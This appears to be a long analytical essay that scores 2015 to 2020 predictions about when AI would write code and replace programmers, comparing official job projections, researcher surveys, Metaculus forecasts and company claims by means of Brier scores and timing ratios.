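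The count fell slightly faster once these tools had spread, by 13% from 2023 to 2024 compared with an average of about 10% a year from 2016 to 2023. AI may have contributed to the difference, but a single year is weak evidence.

Programmers' median pay rose by 29% between 2014 and 2025, while the median for all workers rose by 43%. This also suggests weak demand for people with this job title, but the best-paid programmers may have become developers, which would hold down the median for those who remained.

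The direction of the bureau's forecast was right from the start, but its explanation has changed. In 2015 it attributed the decline to offshoring and did not cite AI. By 2024 it was citing automation, including AI, and the movement of skilled tasks to developers.

Total employment of developers has not collapsed. About 1.72 million people worked as developers in 2025, and in August 2026 the bureau projected 10% growth by 2035, partly because companies need people to build AI products. Its researchers had written in early 2025, according to Slashdot, that there was "no clear evidence" that productivity gains would outweigh the demand for labour.

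Total employment could grow even as it became much harder for beginners to enter the profession. For example, if a tenth of developers are under 26, and their number falls by a fifth while the number of older developers grows by 4%, total employment rises by 1.6%. The official counts above don't separate developers by age, so they can't show whether young developers are losing jobs to AI.

Even a clear fall in junior hiring would have several possible causes besides AI:

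| Possible cause | Why companies would hire fewer developers | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Projects that pay off years later become less attractive | Cuts across many kinds of staff, deepest at companies that depend on borrowing or investors |
| The end of a pandemic hiring boom | Companies already have more developers than they need | Cuts concentrated at companies that had grown fastest |
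| Tax rules that delay the deduction of developers' pay | Each developer costs more in the short run | Cuts in countries with the rule but not in others |
| Reclassification | None; the same people are counted under another title | A matching rise in a neighbouring occupation |
| AI | Experienced staff with AI do the work that beginners used to do | Cuts among beginners in jobs that AI can do, but not among beginners in other jobs at the same company |

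Comparing people within one company is especially useful, because its interest costs and past overhiring affect all its staff. The test is better if it compares young developers with beginners in jobs where AI is of little use, as well as with older developers, because companies short of money often stop hiring beginners first. If only the young developers do worse, AI becomes a much more likely cause, although a tax rule that applies only to software work could produce the same pattern.

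The timing of a fall also helps identify its cause. A fall that began in 2022 could hardly be due to coding agents, which were still nearly useless on real codebases a year later, but it could be due to what employers expected AI to do. A fall that began in 2025 would be easier to attribute to the tools themselves.

### Which of these forecasts can be scored?

The official projections can be scored by comparing the projected number of jobs with the actual number. The Brier score and the timing ratio don't apply because the projections give no probabilities or milestone dates. The bureau made two more projections for programmers before 2020. It projected an 8% fall in jobs from 2016 to 2026 and a 7% fall from 2018 to 2028, the latter given in Vault's *Computer Programmers*.

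| Forecast | Can it be scored? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 48% for programmers, 4.2% for application developers | No, it has no deadline | Machines can't yet do all of either job |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017: a 50% chance by 2061 that computers can do most professions | Not yet | Open |
| Webb, 2019: exposure of each occupation to AI | No, an exposure score has no deadline | Open to interpretation |
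| Official, December 2015: 302,200 programmers in 2024 | Yes | 121,200, so the projection was 2.5 times too high |
| Official, December 2015: 1.30 million developers in 2024 | Yes, allowing for changed job categories | 1.72 million in 2025, so the projection was about a quarter too low |
| Official, 2016 to 2026: 8% fewer programmers | When the 2026 count comes out | Already 59% fewer by 2024 |
| Official, 2018 to 2028: 7% fewer programmers | When the 2028 count comes out | Open, but the count was still falling in 2024 |

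## What did forecasting platforms and trend extrapolators predict?

Predictions on forecasting websites can be scored, unlike most company ones, because users attach probabilities to dates and somebody rules on whether each event has happened. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, publishes two combined forecasts for most questions. The community prediction is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to users who have been right before. Few of the site's early questions were about code, so it recorded little of what careful amateurs then expected from automated programming.

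### Three early questions about code

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) collected 259 questions about AI from Metaculus. Three early questions were about writing code, and only one has a known result.

Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* opened on 31 December 2016 and stopped taking forecasts on 1 January 2020. The 170 forecasters gave a median date of 16 November 2026, with a 25% chance by 27 March 2023 and a 75% chance by July 2032. Metaculus resolved the question with the date 7 July 2021, more than 20 months before the forecasters' 25% date. The Codex paper came out that day, so Codex was presumably the reason.

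The crowd expected the event 6.9 years after the closing date, and it happened after 1.5, so the timing ratio is 0.22. That may be a little harsh, because some of the 170 forecasters probably made a forecast in 2017 and never revised it. Measured from the opening date, the ratio is 0.46. The researchers surveyed in autumn 2019 had ratios of 0.18 to 0.22 for simple Python, so the two groups were about equally far off at about the same time. If the event is dated to GPT-4o's 90% on HumanEval, the crowd's ratio from the closing date is 0.64.

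The forecast can also be scored as a yes-or-no question about whether success would come by the end of 2021, when Metaculus had planned to resolve the question. The crowd gave this less than a 25% chance. Because it did happen by then, the crowd's squared error is above 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

A user called Anthony posted a second question, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, and the median probability from 108 forecasters was 63%. Judging by its number on the site, the question was posted between the end of 2016 and January 2020. Its tags include the card games Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, whose cards state their rules in short English sentences. In 2016 DeepMind researchers had trained a network to turn such cards into code.

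The 63% is surprisingly close to the crowd's forecast on the first question, where a straight line between the 50% date and the 75% date passes through 64% at the start of 2030. The questions are not identical, so this may be partly luck, but surveyed researchers often contradicted themselves when asked the same question in two forms. Metaculus had not yet resolved Anthony's question in October 2024. If the answer is yes, which looks very likely given what coding agents could do by 2026, the squared error will be 0.14. If a strict judge decides that the agents are not "reliable", it will be 0.40.

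The third question was when AIs would program programs that can program AIs. It required an AI that could, on request, build a general-purpose programming system that could in turn write a speech-transcribing neural network from scratch. In September 2025, the median forecast among its 626 forecasters was April 2028. This figure comes from the list of related questions beside LordNPython (2023), *When will a free and public AI be able to write...*, a question about working programs of at least 50,000 lines.

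That forecast is too recent to count as one from before 2021, and the question's wording is ambiguous. Any good recent coding model can write a short script that trains a standard speech recogniser on public recordings. Some users thought this fairly ordinary task already satisfied the question. Others took "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent the network's design, which would be a step towards AI that improves itself. Metaculus annulled LordNPython's own question after a year.

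People write questions about things they expect to matter soon, so there may have been few questions about code because few users were thinking about it. Users may also have had no good way to define success. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which was tied to a public coding benchmark and counted only coding problems solved on the first try, opened on 18 June 2021, soon after the APPS collection of problems came out. Copilot's preview followed 11 days later.

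### A programming interview among other tests

Metaculus users were much more interested in general AI, meaning a single system that can do many different things. Two questions, which Alexander calls "Easy" and "Hard", drew thousands of forecasts. The "Easy" question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020 and requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The "Hard" system must do well in programming interviews, build a Lego set and answer questions at an expert's level in every field. Both systems must also pass for human in conversation and explain their choices.

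Only the second includes programming, and forecasts for it are almost no guide to when machines will be able to program. The system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the hardest one. If four independent tests each have an 80% chance of being within reach by 2030, the chance that all four will be is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Someone could have expected machines to pass programming interviews in 2022 and still have forecast 2040 because they expected the Lego test to take that long.

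These questions do show how the crowd reacted to GPT-3. Alexander recounts that the median for "Easy" began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after the model came out. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason he could find, and fell again in April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM. Codex came out between the two drops, but Alexander mentions no reaction to it.

Alexander concluded that users had overreacted to GPT-3, but that now looks doubtful. By September 2025 the median for "Easy" was April 2027, much closer to 2033 than to the dates that came before and after. Although the 2027 date is itself only a forecast, it suggests that the crowd's first reaction was good and that it was wrong to reverse most of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee whom Alexander quotes, had a kinder explanation for sudden moves in general. He thought that striking events make people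 rethink their arguments, so a forecast can shift at the time of an event without the event being the real reason.

### How good is Metaculus on AI?

One badly missed question about code is a thin basis for judging a website, but its wider record is easier to measure. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, compared its forecasts with a rule that requires no knowledge of the subject. If *n* earlier questions in the same category have resolved and *k* of them resolved yes, the rule gives the next question a probability of

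*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten questions, three of which resolved yes, for example, it gives 4/12, or 33%. Grilo averaged each method's Brier score over the whole time a question was open.

| Yes-or-no questions | Base-rate rule | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All subjects | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The rule covers 1,372 questions, 56 of them about AI, while the site's forecasts cover 1,735, 64 of them about AI. The rule is easy to beat because it does barely better than always answering 50%. The Metaculus prediction beat it by 0.088 on AI and by 0.125 on all subjects. Alexander reported these gaps as 0.88 and 1.25, which must be a misplaced decimal point, because two Brier scores can't differ by more than 1.

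He also described the improvement on AI questions as about half the usual size. It was actually 70% of the usual size for the Metaculus prediction and less than a third for the plain community prediction (0.038 against 0.120). Knowing which users to trust evidently made a large difference on AI questions and almost none elsewhere.

Early forecasts are more useful than late ones, but they were less accurate. A tenth of the way through a question's life, the community prediction scored 0.226 on AI questions and 0.160 on questions across all subjects (lower is better). The AI score was only slightly better than chance.

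In May 2023 Metaculus responded to critics who had called its AI forecasts "near chance". Its staff argued that the community's Brier score of 0.207 on 64 AI questions was respectable. When an event has a true chance *p*, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.25 at 50%. In the staff's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd that gave the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

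This is a good defence of the crowd's honesty about its uncertainty, but it does less to show that the forecasts were useful, because a crowd that can only say 40% or 60% gives people little information. Metaculus also has an obvious interest in the answer, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data.

The site did better on 88 AI questions whose answer was a number or a date. The staff scored these with the continuous ranked probability score:

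CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *o*])² d*x*

They rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1. *F*(*x*) is the probability a forecaster gives to an answer of *x* or less, *o* is the true answer, and the bracketed term is 0 when *x* is below the true answer and 1 otherwise. The result is the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the answer be *x* or less?" The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. Here the Metaculus prediction, at 0.103, was slightly worse than the plain median.

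A crowd's forecasts can score decently and still be biased in one direction. Dillon checked for this using the median forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, these forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, unbiased forecasts would produce a result that low about one time in forty. But AI developments tend to arrive together, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The questions were also short, with a median life of 77 days.

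Of the 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, which is near the bottom of the range of 6 to 16 that the crowd's probabilities implied for that point. Six of the seven came earlier than predicted, but Dillon explained that this doesn't show that events generally came early. When most questions concern events ten or twenty years off, only those that came early can have resolved after a few years.

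Metaculus users were therefore, if anything, a little too optimistic about AI in the short run, but their one resolved forecast about code gave a date that was far too late. Benchmarks may be another exception, since Javier Prieto found the site's users underconfident about progress on them. Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, asked whether that pattern would hold for new questions.

### From lower error to working code

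Some forecasters of 2018 to 2020 distrusted intuition, including the averaged intuition of a crowd, and started from measurements. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's prediction error *L*, which is high when the model gave little probability to the text that actually came next, falls steadily with the computing power *C* used to train it:

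*L*(*C*) ≈ *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

Here *a* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. This is slow progress, but the trend was very regular, and laboratories had the money to increase computing power by several more factors of ten.

Forecasting programming skill from prediction error also requires knowing how the two are related, and in 2020 nobody had measured that relationship for code. A toy calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a program contains *m* decisions that must all be right, such as which variable to update or where a loop stops, and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. The whole program then works with probability *q*^*m*.

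| Chance of getting each decision right | Program with 10 decisions | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A model whose accuracy on each decision rises from 90% to 99% goes from useless to fairly good at writing programs that require 50 decisions. Someone who watched only those programs would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap, even though the model improved gradually.

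A forecaster in 2020 could have drawn up this table but could not have known where GPT-3 belonged in it. The measured error is an average over all text, and most fragments of a program, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable's name, are easy to predict. The few decisions that determine whether the program works hardly affect the average. These decisions also aren't independent, since one early misunderstanding can ruin everything after it, while a model that runs its own code can find and fix mistakes.

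Chen and colleagues provided the missing measurement in their Codex paper. They trained models of several sizes and found that the error on code fell with the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13. By that formula, going from 300 million to 12 billion parameters cuts the error by about 38%. Over the same range, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt rose from 13% to 29%. Forecasters could now extrapolate a trend for writing short functions, although machines were already writing them by then.

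### What the extrapolators said in 2020

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen made the boldest case for the second step. A model that predicts text first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. After that, it can reduce its error further only by learning facts and some reasoning, because its remaining mistakes depend on them. Small late reductions in error can therefore bring large gains in ability. On this view, networks larger than GPT-3 would keep acquiring skills that nobody had designed into them.

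The argument applies well to code. Once a model has learned to close brackets, it can get better at predicting the next line of a function only by working out what the function is for. Branwen's mechanism was much closer to how machines learned to program than anything in the program-synthesis literature of the time. But the hypothesis doesn't specify which skill appears at which level of prediction error, so it can't predict when models will learn to program or acquire any other skill.

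Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did give a date in her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Her method doesn't use the link between error and skill. According to Alexander's summary, she assumed that an AI as capable as a person needs about as much computing power as a human brain, then estimated how much more it would take to train one. That training run would have cost trillions of dollars in 2020, but computing gets cheaper every year and companies become willing to spend more, so at some point the cost falls to what a company will pay.

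If a training run costs *K* today and the largest budget is *B*, if the price of computing halves every *h* years and budgets double every *g* years, the wait is

*t* = log₂(*K*/*B*) / (1/*h* + 1/*g*)

If a run costs $1 trillion, the budget is $1 billion, and *h* and *g* are both 2.5 years, the budget is short by a factor of a thousand, or about 2¹⁰, so the wait is 10/0.8, or 12.5 years. These numbers are made up, but they show that a large error about the brain changes the predicted date only moderately. If the run needs ten times as much computing as expected, the wait grows by only about four years.

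Cotra's median forecast was 2052 for AI that, as Alexander describes it, can do everything as well as people. Her calculation doesn't consider programming separately. The date is at most a rough upper limit for automating the whole occupation, since an AI that can do everything can also do a programmer's job. Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her, and partly because she now required less of the AI and had corrected some inputs, including the cost of computing in 2020. The change disappointed Alexander, who had hoped that using an explicit model would keep the forecast from shifting with the mood of the moment.

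Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, revised his forecast without a formal model. In 2015, he gave AI a 10% chance of matching people at almost all economically valuable work by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, from August 2020, moved those dates to 2035 and 2045 and left his 90% date at 2070. This is an unusually clear record of an expert changing his mind, but the forecast again covers programming only as one of many kinds of work.

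Reactions to GPT-3's code that summer were stronger and even less specific. Carmack described a "slight shiver" but gave no year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in July that the hype was "way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes, but he also called it an early glimpse of something that would change the world. None of these statements can be scored, although both men judged the situation better than the researchers who had said "ten years" nine months earlier.

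The people who best understood what was driving progress made no dated forecast about code to compare with the Metaculus crowd's 2026. They were mostly interested in general AI, which they expected to be decades away. Someone who relied only on the 2052 median would have had no warning that Codex was a year away.

### The case that scaling would stall

There were several good reasons to expect the curve to bend soon, and the simplest was cost. OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing elevenfold a year. If a run cost $5 million that year and the price of computing halved every two years, the same trend would have required a run costing about $1 trillion in 2024. Growth plainly could not continue at that rate, and it slowed. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that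 training computation grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024.

The researchers who measured the scaling laws also had doubts about how far scaling could go. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas for computing power and for data would eventually contradict each other, so the trend had to break down somewhere. The GPT-3 paper warned that scaling might run into the limits of learning by prediction, and might already be doing so. Training by prediction gives every fragment of text the same importance, whether it is a comma or a crucial line of code.

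Other critics thought a model's error could keep falling without the model ever gaining the skill. Chollet made this kind of argument against deep learning in 2017, and on the Keras Blog he looked instead to models "closer to general-purpose computer programs". In August 2020, Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 on short stories about everyday situations, found that its continuations were often absurd, and concluded that it had no real grasp of the world it was writing about.

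These critics were wrong about short functions within a year or so, but how models came to write them supports part of the critics' case. A forecaster who extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have expected the breakthrough to need a bigger model. Instead it came from Codex, which was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3 but had further training on public code. The later levels also needed more than size. For example, AlphaCode filtered many attempts, and the models that won contests in 2025 reasoned at length.

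## How do the predictions compare on one scale?

Eleven predictions from 2015 to 2020 name an event and a date clearly enough to compare in one table. For the surveys, the predicted date is the median among respondents who named years. The last two columns give the date of the event by a lenient and a strict standard, followed by the timing ratio. "Open" means the event had not clearly happened by December 2026, so its ratio has only a lower bound.

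| Forecaster | Kind | Made | Event and nearest level | Predicted date | Lenient outcome | Strict outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Researchers | June 2016 | Simple Python (1) | 2026 | July 2021: 0.51 | May 2024: 0.80 |
| The same survey | Researchers | June 2016 | The job of AI researcher (5) | 2066 | Open: at least 0.21 | Open: at least 0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues' respondents | Researchers | October 2019 | Simple Python (1) | 2029 | July 2021: 0.18 | May 2024: 0.46 |
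| The same survey | Researchers | October 2019 | Finding a serious vulnerability (3) | 2025 | November 2024: 0.85 | August 2025: 0.97 |
| The same survey | Researchers | October 2019 | Winning at DEF CON (2) | 2024 | Open: at least 1.2 | Open: at least 1.2 |
| Oak Ridge laboratory | Computer scientists | December 2017 | Most code (4) | 2040 | Autumn 2025: 0.36 | Open: at least 0.41 |
| Mark Cuban | Company leader | February 2017 | Programmers out of work (5) | 2022 | Open: at least 1.9 | Open: at least 1.9 |
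| Mark Cuban, revised | Company leader | May 2019 | Programmers out of work (5) | 2039 | Open: at least 0.38 | Open: at least 0.38 |
| Gartner | Analysts | October 2018 | AI co-developers on 40% of projects (3) | End of 2022 | 2023 or 2024: 1.2 to 1.5 | Open: at least 1.5 |
| Forrester | Analysts | September 2020 | Bots beside developers (3) | 2030 | June 2021: 0.08 | February 2026: 0.54 |
| Metaculus users | Platform | January 2020 | Programs that write programs (1) | November 2026 | July 2021: 0.22 | May 2024: 0.64 |

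Under the lenient standard for Gartner's prediction, a project counts if at least one person on it uses a coding assistant. Under the strict standard, the project must have an AI that completes tasks on its own, and it is very unlikely that 40% of projects had one before December 2024. For Forrester's prediction, the strict standard is a bot that can do a day's work.

Several well-known predictions are missing from this comparison. The official projections for programmers give no dates, Frey and Osborne's probabilities have no deadline, and nobody measured the outcome of Gartner's low-code forecast. Forrester's expectation that its bots would affect the market in five to ten years is known only from the firm's own 2023 account, so it fails the source test. The opening date of Anthony's question about turning described rules into code is uncertain by about three years.

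Forecasts of general AI can't fill these gaps. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when a researcher expected human-level AI and when the same researcher expected the milestones.

Turning a prediction into a single date also takes some judgement. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, faced this problem with 95 predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. When a prediction gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and when it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to decide case by case whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date.

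The table treats "by 2040" and "within ten years" as end dates. Treating them as ranges would halve the predicted wait and double the ratio. The Oak Ridge ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.71, making that forecast look fairly good, while Gartner's would rise from between 1.2 and 1.5 to between 2.5 and 3, making its forecast look much worse.

### Brier scores

Only the surveys and Metaculus include probabilities for their dates. The 2019 survey's probabilities are the most useful because some respondents gave the chance of each event within one, five and ten years. The table shows the median chance, what happened, and the squared error.

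| Event | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python | 8%, no: 0.01 | 40%, yes: 0.36 | 70%, yes: 0.09 |
| Find a serious vulnerability | 10%, no: 0.01 | 50%, just missed: 0.25 | 80%, yes: 0.04 |
| Win at DEF CON | 2%, no: 0.00 | 20%, no: 0.04 | 50%, open: 0.25 either way |

The nine scores average 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the one-year questions were easy, and by 2026 a ten-year question could have resolved as a yes but not yet as a no. The five-year answers have neither problem, and they average 0.22, only slightly better than 0.25. Using the strict date for Python, May 2024, doesn't change this, because it was also within five years of the survey.

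The form of the question made a bigger difference. The 11 people who named years for the Python milestone gave it a 10% chance within five years. Their squared error was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for those who gave probabilities.

Deadlines can also produce misleading scores. A few weeks after the five-year deadline, Google announced that its AI had found a flaw in SQLite. Zhang and colleagues call such a near miss a "close-call counterfactual". A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, but someone who had said 90% would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.01 because of those few weeks. This is a good reason to use timing ratios alongside Brier scores.

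The probabilities allow one direct comparison, between Metaculus users and surveyed researchers, and neither group clearly did better. Metaculus users gave less than a 25% chance that programs would write programs by the end of 2021, for a squared error above 0.56. A straight line between the researchers' one-year and five-year answers gives about an 18% chance that AI would write simple Python by then, for a squared error of 0.67. The Metaculus users' exact probability is unknown and could also have been below 18%.

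### Forecasts that are not yet due

A forecast for 2040 gets a score as soon as its event happens, but until then it has only a lower bound. In December 2026, the lower bound for the Oak Ridge forecast is 9/22, or 0.41. If the event had happened by then, the forecast would have scored 0.41 or less, so it could have proved far too late but not accurate or too early.

This makes long forecasts as a group look worse than they are. Suppose ten people each predicted at the start of 2017 that a different event would take 20 years, and that the ten events will actually take 5, 8, 12.5, 16, 20, 20, 25, 32, 50 and 80 years. The geometric mean of the ten ratios is exactly 1, so the group has no bias. By December 2026, however, only the first two events have happened. Their ratios are 0.25 and 0.4, so anyone who averaged only these would conclude that events happened in about a third of the predicted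 time.

The real table shows the same effect. Six of the predicted dates had passed by December 2026: the 2016 date for Python, the dates for finding a vulnerability and winning at DEF CON, Cuban's first deadline, Gartner's, and the Metaculus date. By the lenient standard, three of the six events came early and three came late or are overdue, and the median ratio is about 1.0 to 1.1. Three other forecasts already have lenient scores, though their dates have not yet arrived: the 2019 Python forecast, Oak Ridge's, and Forrester's. Their ratios run from 0.08 to 0.36, and none could have been above 0.72. These three account for much of the impression that forecasters predicted dates that were too late.

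Counting only forecasts that are due has the opposite bias, because it over-represents people who named early dates, who are more likely to have been too early. Keeping every forecast and treating the open ones as lower bounds avoids both problems, because a median depends only on the order of the ratios. Cuban's first forecast will end up above 1.9, so it belongs near the top of the list whatever its final ratio. The forecast about AI researchers could still end up almost anywhere above 0.21, so its position is uncertain and the median is a range.

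If we count this way and leave out Cuban's revision of his own forecast, the median ratio is between 0.43 and 0.66 by the lenient standard, meaning events typically took about half to two-thirds of the predicted time. By the strict standard, the median is at least 0.72 and could be above 1, so we can't tell whether forecasters generally predicted events too late or too early.

### Which kind of forecaster did best?

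The ranges in this table leave out the forecast about AI researchers, which isn't due until 2066, but the medians include it.

| Group | Forecasts | Lenient median | Lenient range | Strict median | Strict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers | 5 | 0.51 to 0.85 | 0.18 to at least 1.2 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.46 to at least 1.2 |
| Company leaders and analysts | 3 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.08 to at least 1.9 | At least 1.5 | 0.54 to at least 1.9 |
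| Metaculus users | 1 | 0.22 | | 0.64 | |
| Oak Ridge | 1 | 0.36 | | At least 0.41 | |

By either standard, the median researcher forecast was too late and the median company forecast was too early. Every other difference between the groups depends on the choice of dates, including their order of accuracy. Metaculus users have the worst ratio by the lenient standard but did better than the typical company by the strict one.

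A median close to 1 can hide large errors that cancel out. By the lenient standard, researchers' three resolved forecasts were off by factors of 5.6, 2.0 and 1.2, while the company forecasts were off by factors of about 13, at least 1.9, and 1.2 to 1.5. The middle error is about a factor of two in both groups. By the strict standard, researchers did better, with a middle error of 1.25 compared with at least 1.85 for the companies. But the strict standard moves every outcome later, which automatically favors forecasters who predicted dates that were too late over those who predicted dates that were too early.

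Even the difference in direction could easily be chance. Without the forecast for 2066, researchers and companies have seven ratios between them, three of which are from companies. There are 35 ways to pick three ratios from the seven, and in 31% to 57% of them, the three picked rank at least as high overall as the companies' three. The percentage depends on when a machine wins at DEF CON.

Individuals within a group also differed more than the groups did. Among respondents to the 2019 survey who named years for finding a vulnerability, the middle half gave dates from 2 to 12.5 years away. Measured to November 2024, their ratios range from about 2.6 down to 0.4. The median of 0.85 is good, but asking only one of these 12 researchers could have produced a very bad answer.

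When two forecasts are wrong by the same number of years, the timing ratio also gives a lower score to the one made closer to the event. The 2016 survey and the Metaculus users both expected machines to write simple programs in 2026, which was about five years too late. The survey has a ratio of 0.51 and Metaculus one of 0.22, because the Metaculus users were still giving that date a year and a half before Codex. The lower score is partly fair, since the Metaculus users had seen GPT-2 and the 2016 respondents had not. But both forecasts would have equally misled a reader who only wanted to know the year.

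### Which reasoning did best?

The same forecasts can be sorted by how the forecasters seem to have reached them.

| Reasoning | Forecasts | Lenient ratio | Strict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how hard the task is | Both surveys, Metaculus | Median 0.33 to 0.66 | Median 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Expecting a particular mechanism | Oak Ridge | 0.36 | At least 0.41 |
| Advising companies what to buy | Gartner, Forrester | 1.2 to 1.5, and 0.08 | At least 1.5, and 0.54 |
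| Personal authority | Cuban, first forecast | At least 1.9 | At least 1.9 |
| Analogy with earlier automation | None with a date | | |
| Extrapolating a trend | None with a date | | |

The sorting is rough because neither the surveys nor Metaculus required people to explain their numbers, and some respondents may have extrapolated a trend without saying so. Each kind of reasoning also comes almost entirely from one kind of forecaster. So if the surveys did better than the analysts, it could be because judging difficulty works better than thinking about customers, because researchers know more, or because the surveys asked easier questions.

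Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, ran into this problem when he looked for evidence on whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that very few studies could show which factors had made forecasts accurate. Showing this usually requires randomly assigning forecasters to different methods, which nobody did for automated programming.

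The lack of dated trend extrapolations is particularly unfortunate because there were good reasons to expect them to do well. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two co-authors studied five famous statements about AI, including the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. They found that models generally did better than expert judgement and that experts were overconfident. Grace and colleagues also hoped that experts could use trends, noting that progress in game playing and computer vision had been fairly regular, although individual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

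Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" helps explain why nobody turned the trends into a date. Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and people are often quite good at predicting it. Insight is a new idea, whose timing is very hard to predict. By 2020 the fall in language models' prediction error looked like grind, but nobody could say whether getting from lower error to working code would also need an insight. That step took fairly little, mainly further training on public code. A forecaster who assumed in 2020 that grind would be enough would have been right, but Armstrong and Sotala advise accepting such an assumption only when the forecaster makes a good case for it.

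### Would "ten years" have done as well?

Muehlhauser also found that studies of old forecasts rarely had a baseline, meaning a simple method to compare the forecasts with. Because surveyed researchers so often answered "ten years", a natural baseline is to give that answer for every event.

By the lenient standard, seven of the ten forecasts have a score, again leaving out Cuban's revision. Three of the seven forecasters predicted ten years, the same as the baseline, so they tie with it. Gartner, the Metaculus users and the respondents on vulnerabilities came closer than the baseline. Oak Ridge did worse, because Google's share of AI-written code reached half after 7.8 years.

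Cuban's five-year forecast is still open, but it is already less accurate than the ten-year baseline because almost ten years have passed. For AI researchers' own job, the survey predicted 50 years. The baseline will be more accurate if machines can do that job before late 2038, since 10 and 50 are wrong by the same factor at √(10 × 50), or about 22 years. The comparison for the DEF CON contest is undecided, because a win in August 2026 would favour the survey's five years and a later win would favour the baseline's ten.

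Forecasters therefore beat "ten years" three times, lost twice and tied three times, which is very weak evidence of skill.

Always predicting "five years" would have beaten all seven scored forecasts, but nobody had a good reason to choose that rule in 2016. It looks good now only because we know how long the events took. The ten-year rule is less open to this objection because respondents often gave that answer, years before anyone knew the outcomes.

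Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in predictions of human-level AI. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't measure accuracy because human-level AI had not yet been built, but they argued that experts whose dates were often 50 years apart could not all be drawing on the same reliable knowledge.

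### One surprise behind most of the errors

Four of the seven lenient scores depend on two events eight days apart, the opening of the Copilot preview and the publication of the Codex paper. These four forecasts, the 2016 and 2019 Python forecasts, Metaculus's and Forrester's, were all too late because a language model learned to program from public code. The other three scores also depend on language models, which were used in coding assistants, in writing Google's own code and in finding the flaw in SQLite.

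Errors with a common cause contain less information than independent ones. If *n* errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With seven errors and a correlation of 0.5, that is 7/4, or 1.75. The correlation here is a guess, but any plausible value leaves the table with the weight of two or three independent forecasts at most.

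Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a conclusion by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If OpenAI had never built Codex, DeepMind's AlphaCode would still have shown by February 2022 that a machine could write short programs, and the median ratio of the four forecasts would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.26. The conclusion that these forecasts were too late therefore doesn't depend on Codex.

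The scores depend heavily on when large language models arrived. If Copilot, Codex and AlphaCode had all arrived two years after Codex's actual release, the median score would have been 0.44, and the 2016 forecast would have scored 0.71. Readers would then probably call the 2016 survey fairly accurate, even though its respondents would have known and said exactly the same things.

### Which predictions survive?

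MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, thought Armstrong and Sotala's database was probably skewed because people who believed AI was near were more likely to say so in public.

Selection for striking forecasts affects the groups in the table differently. The two surveys and Metaculus recorded every participant's answer and published the combined result whether or not it was striking. The company forecasts come from interviews, press releases and a paid webinar, where a forecast of little change would have been unlikely to make news. Such selection would make companies look too early and leave researchers unaffected, which would produce the only difference between groups that holds by both standards.

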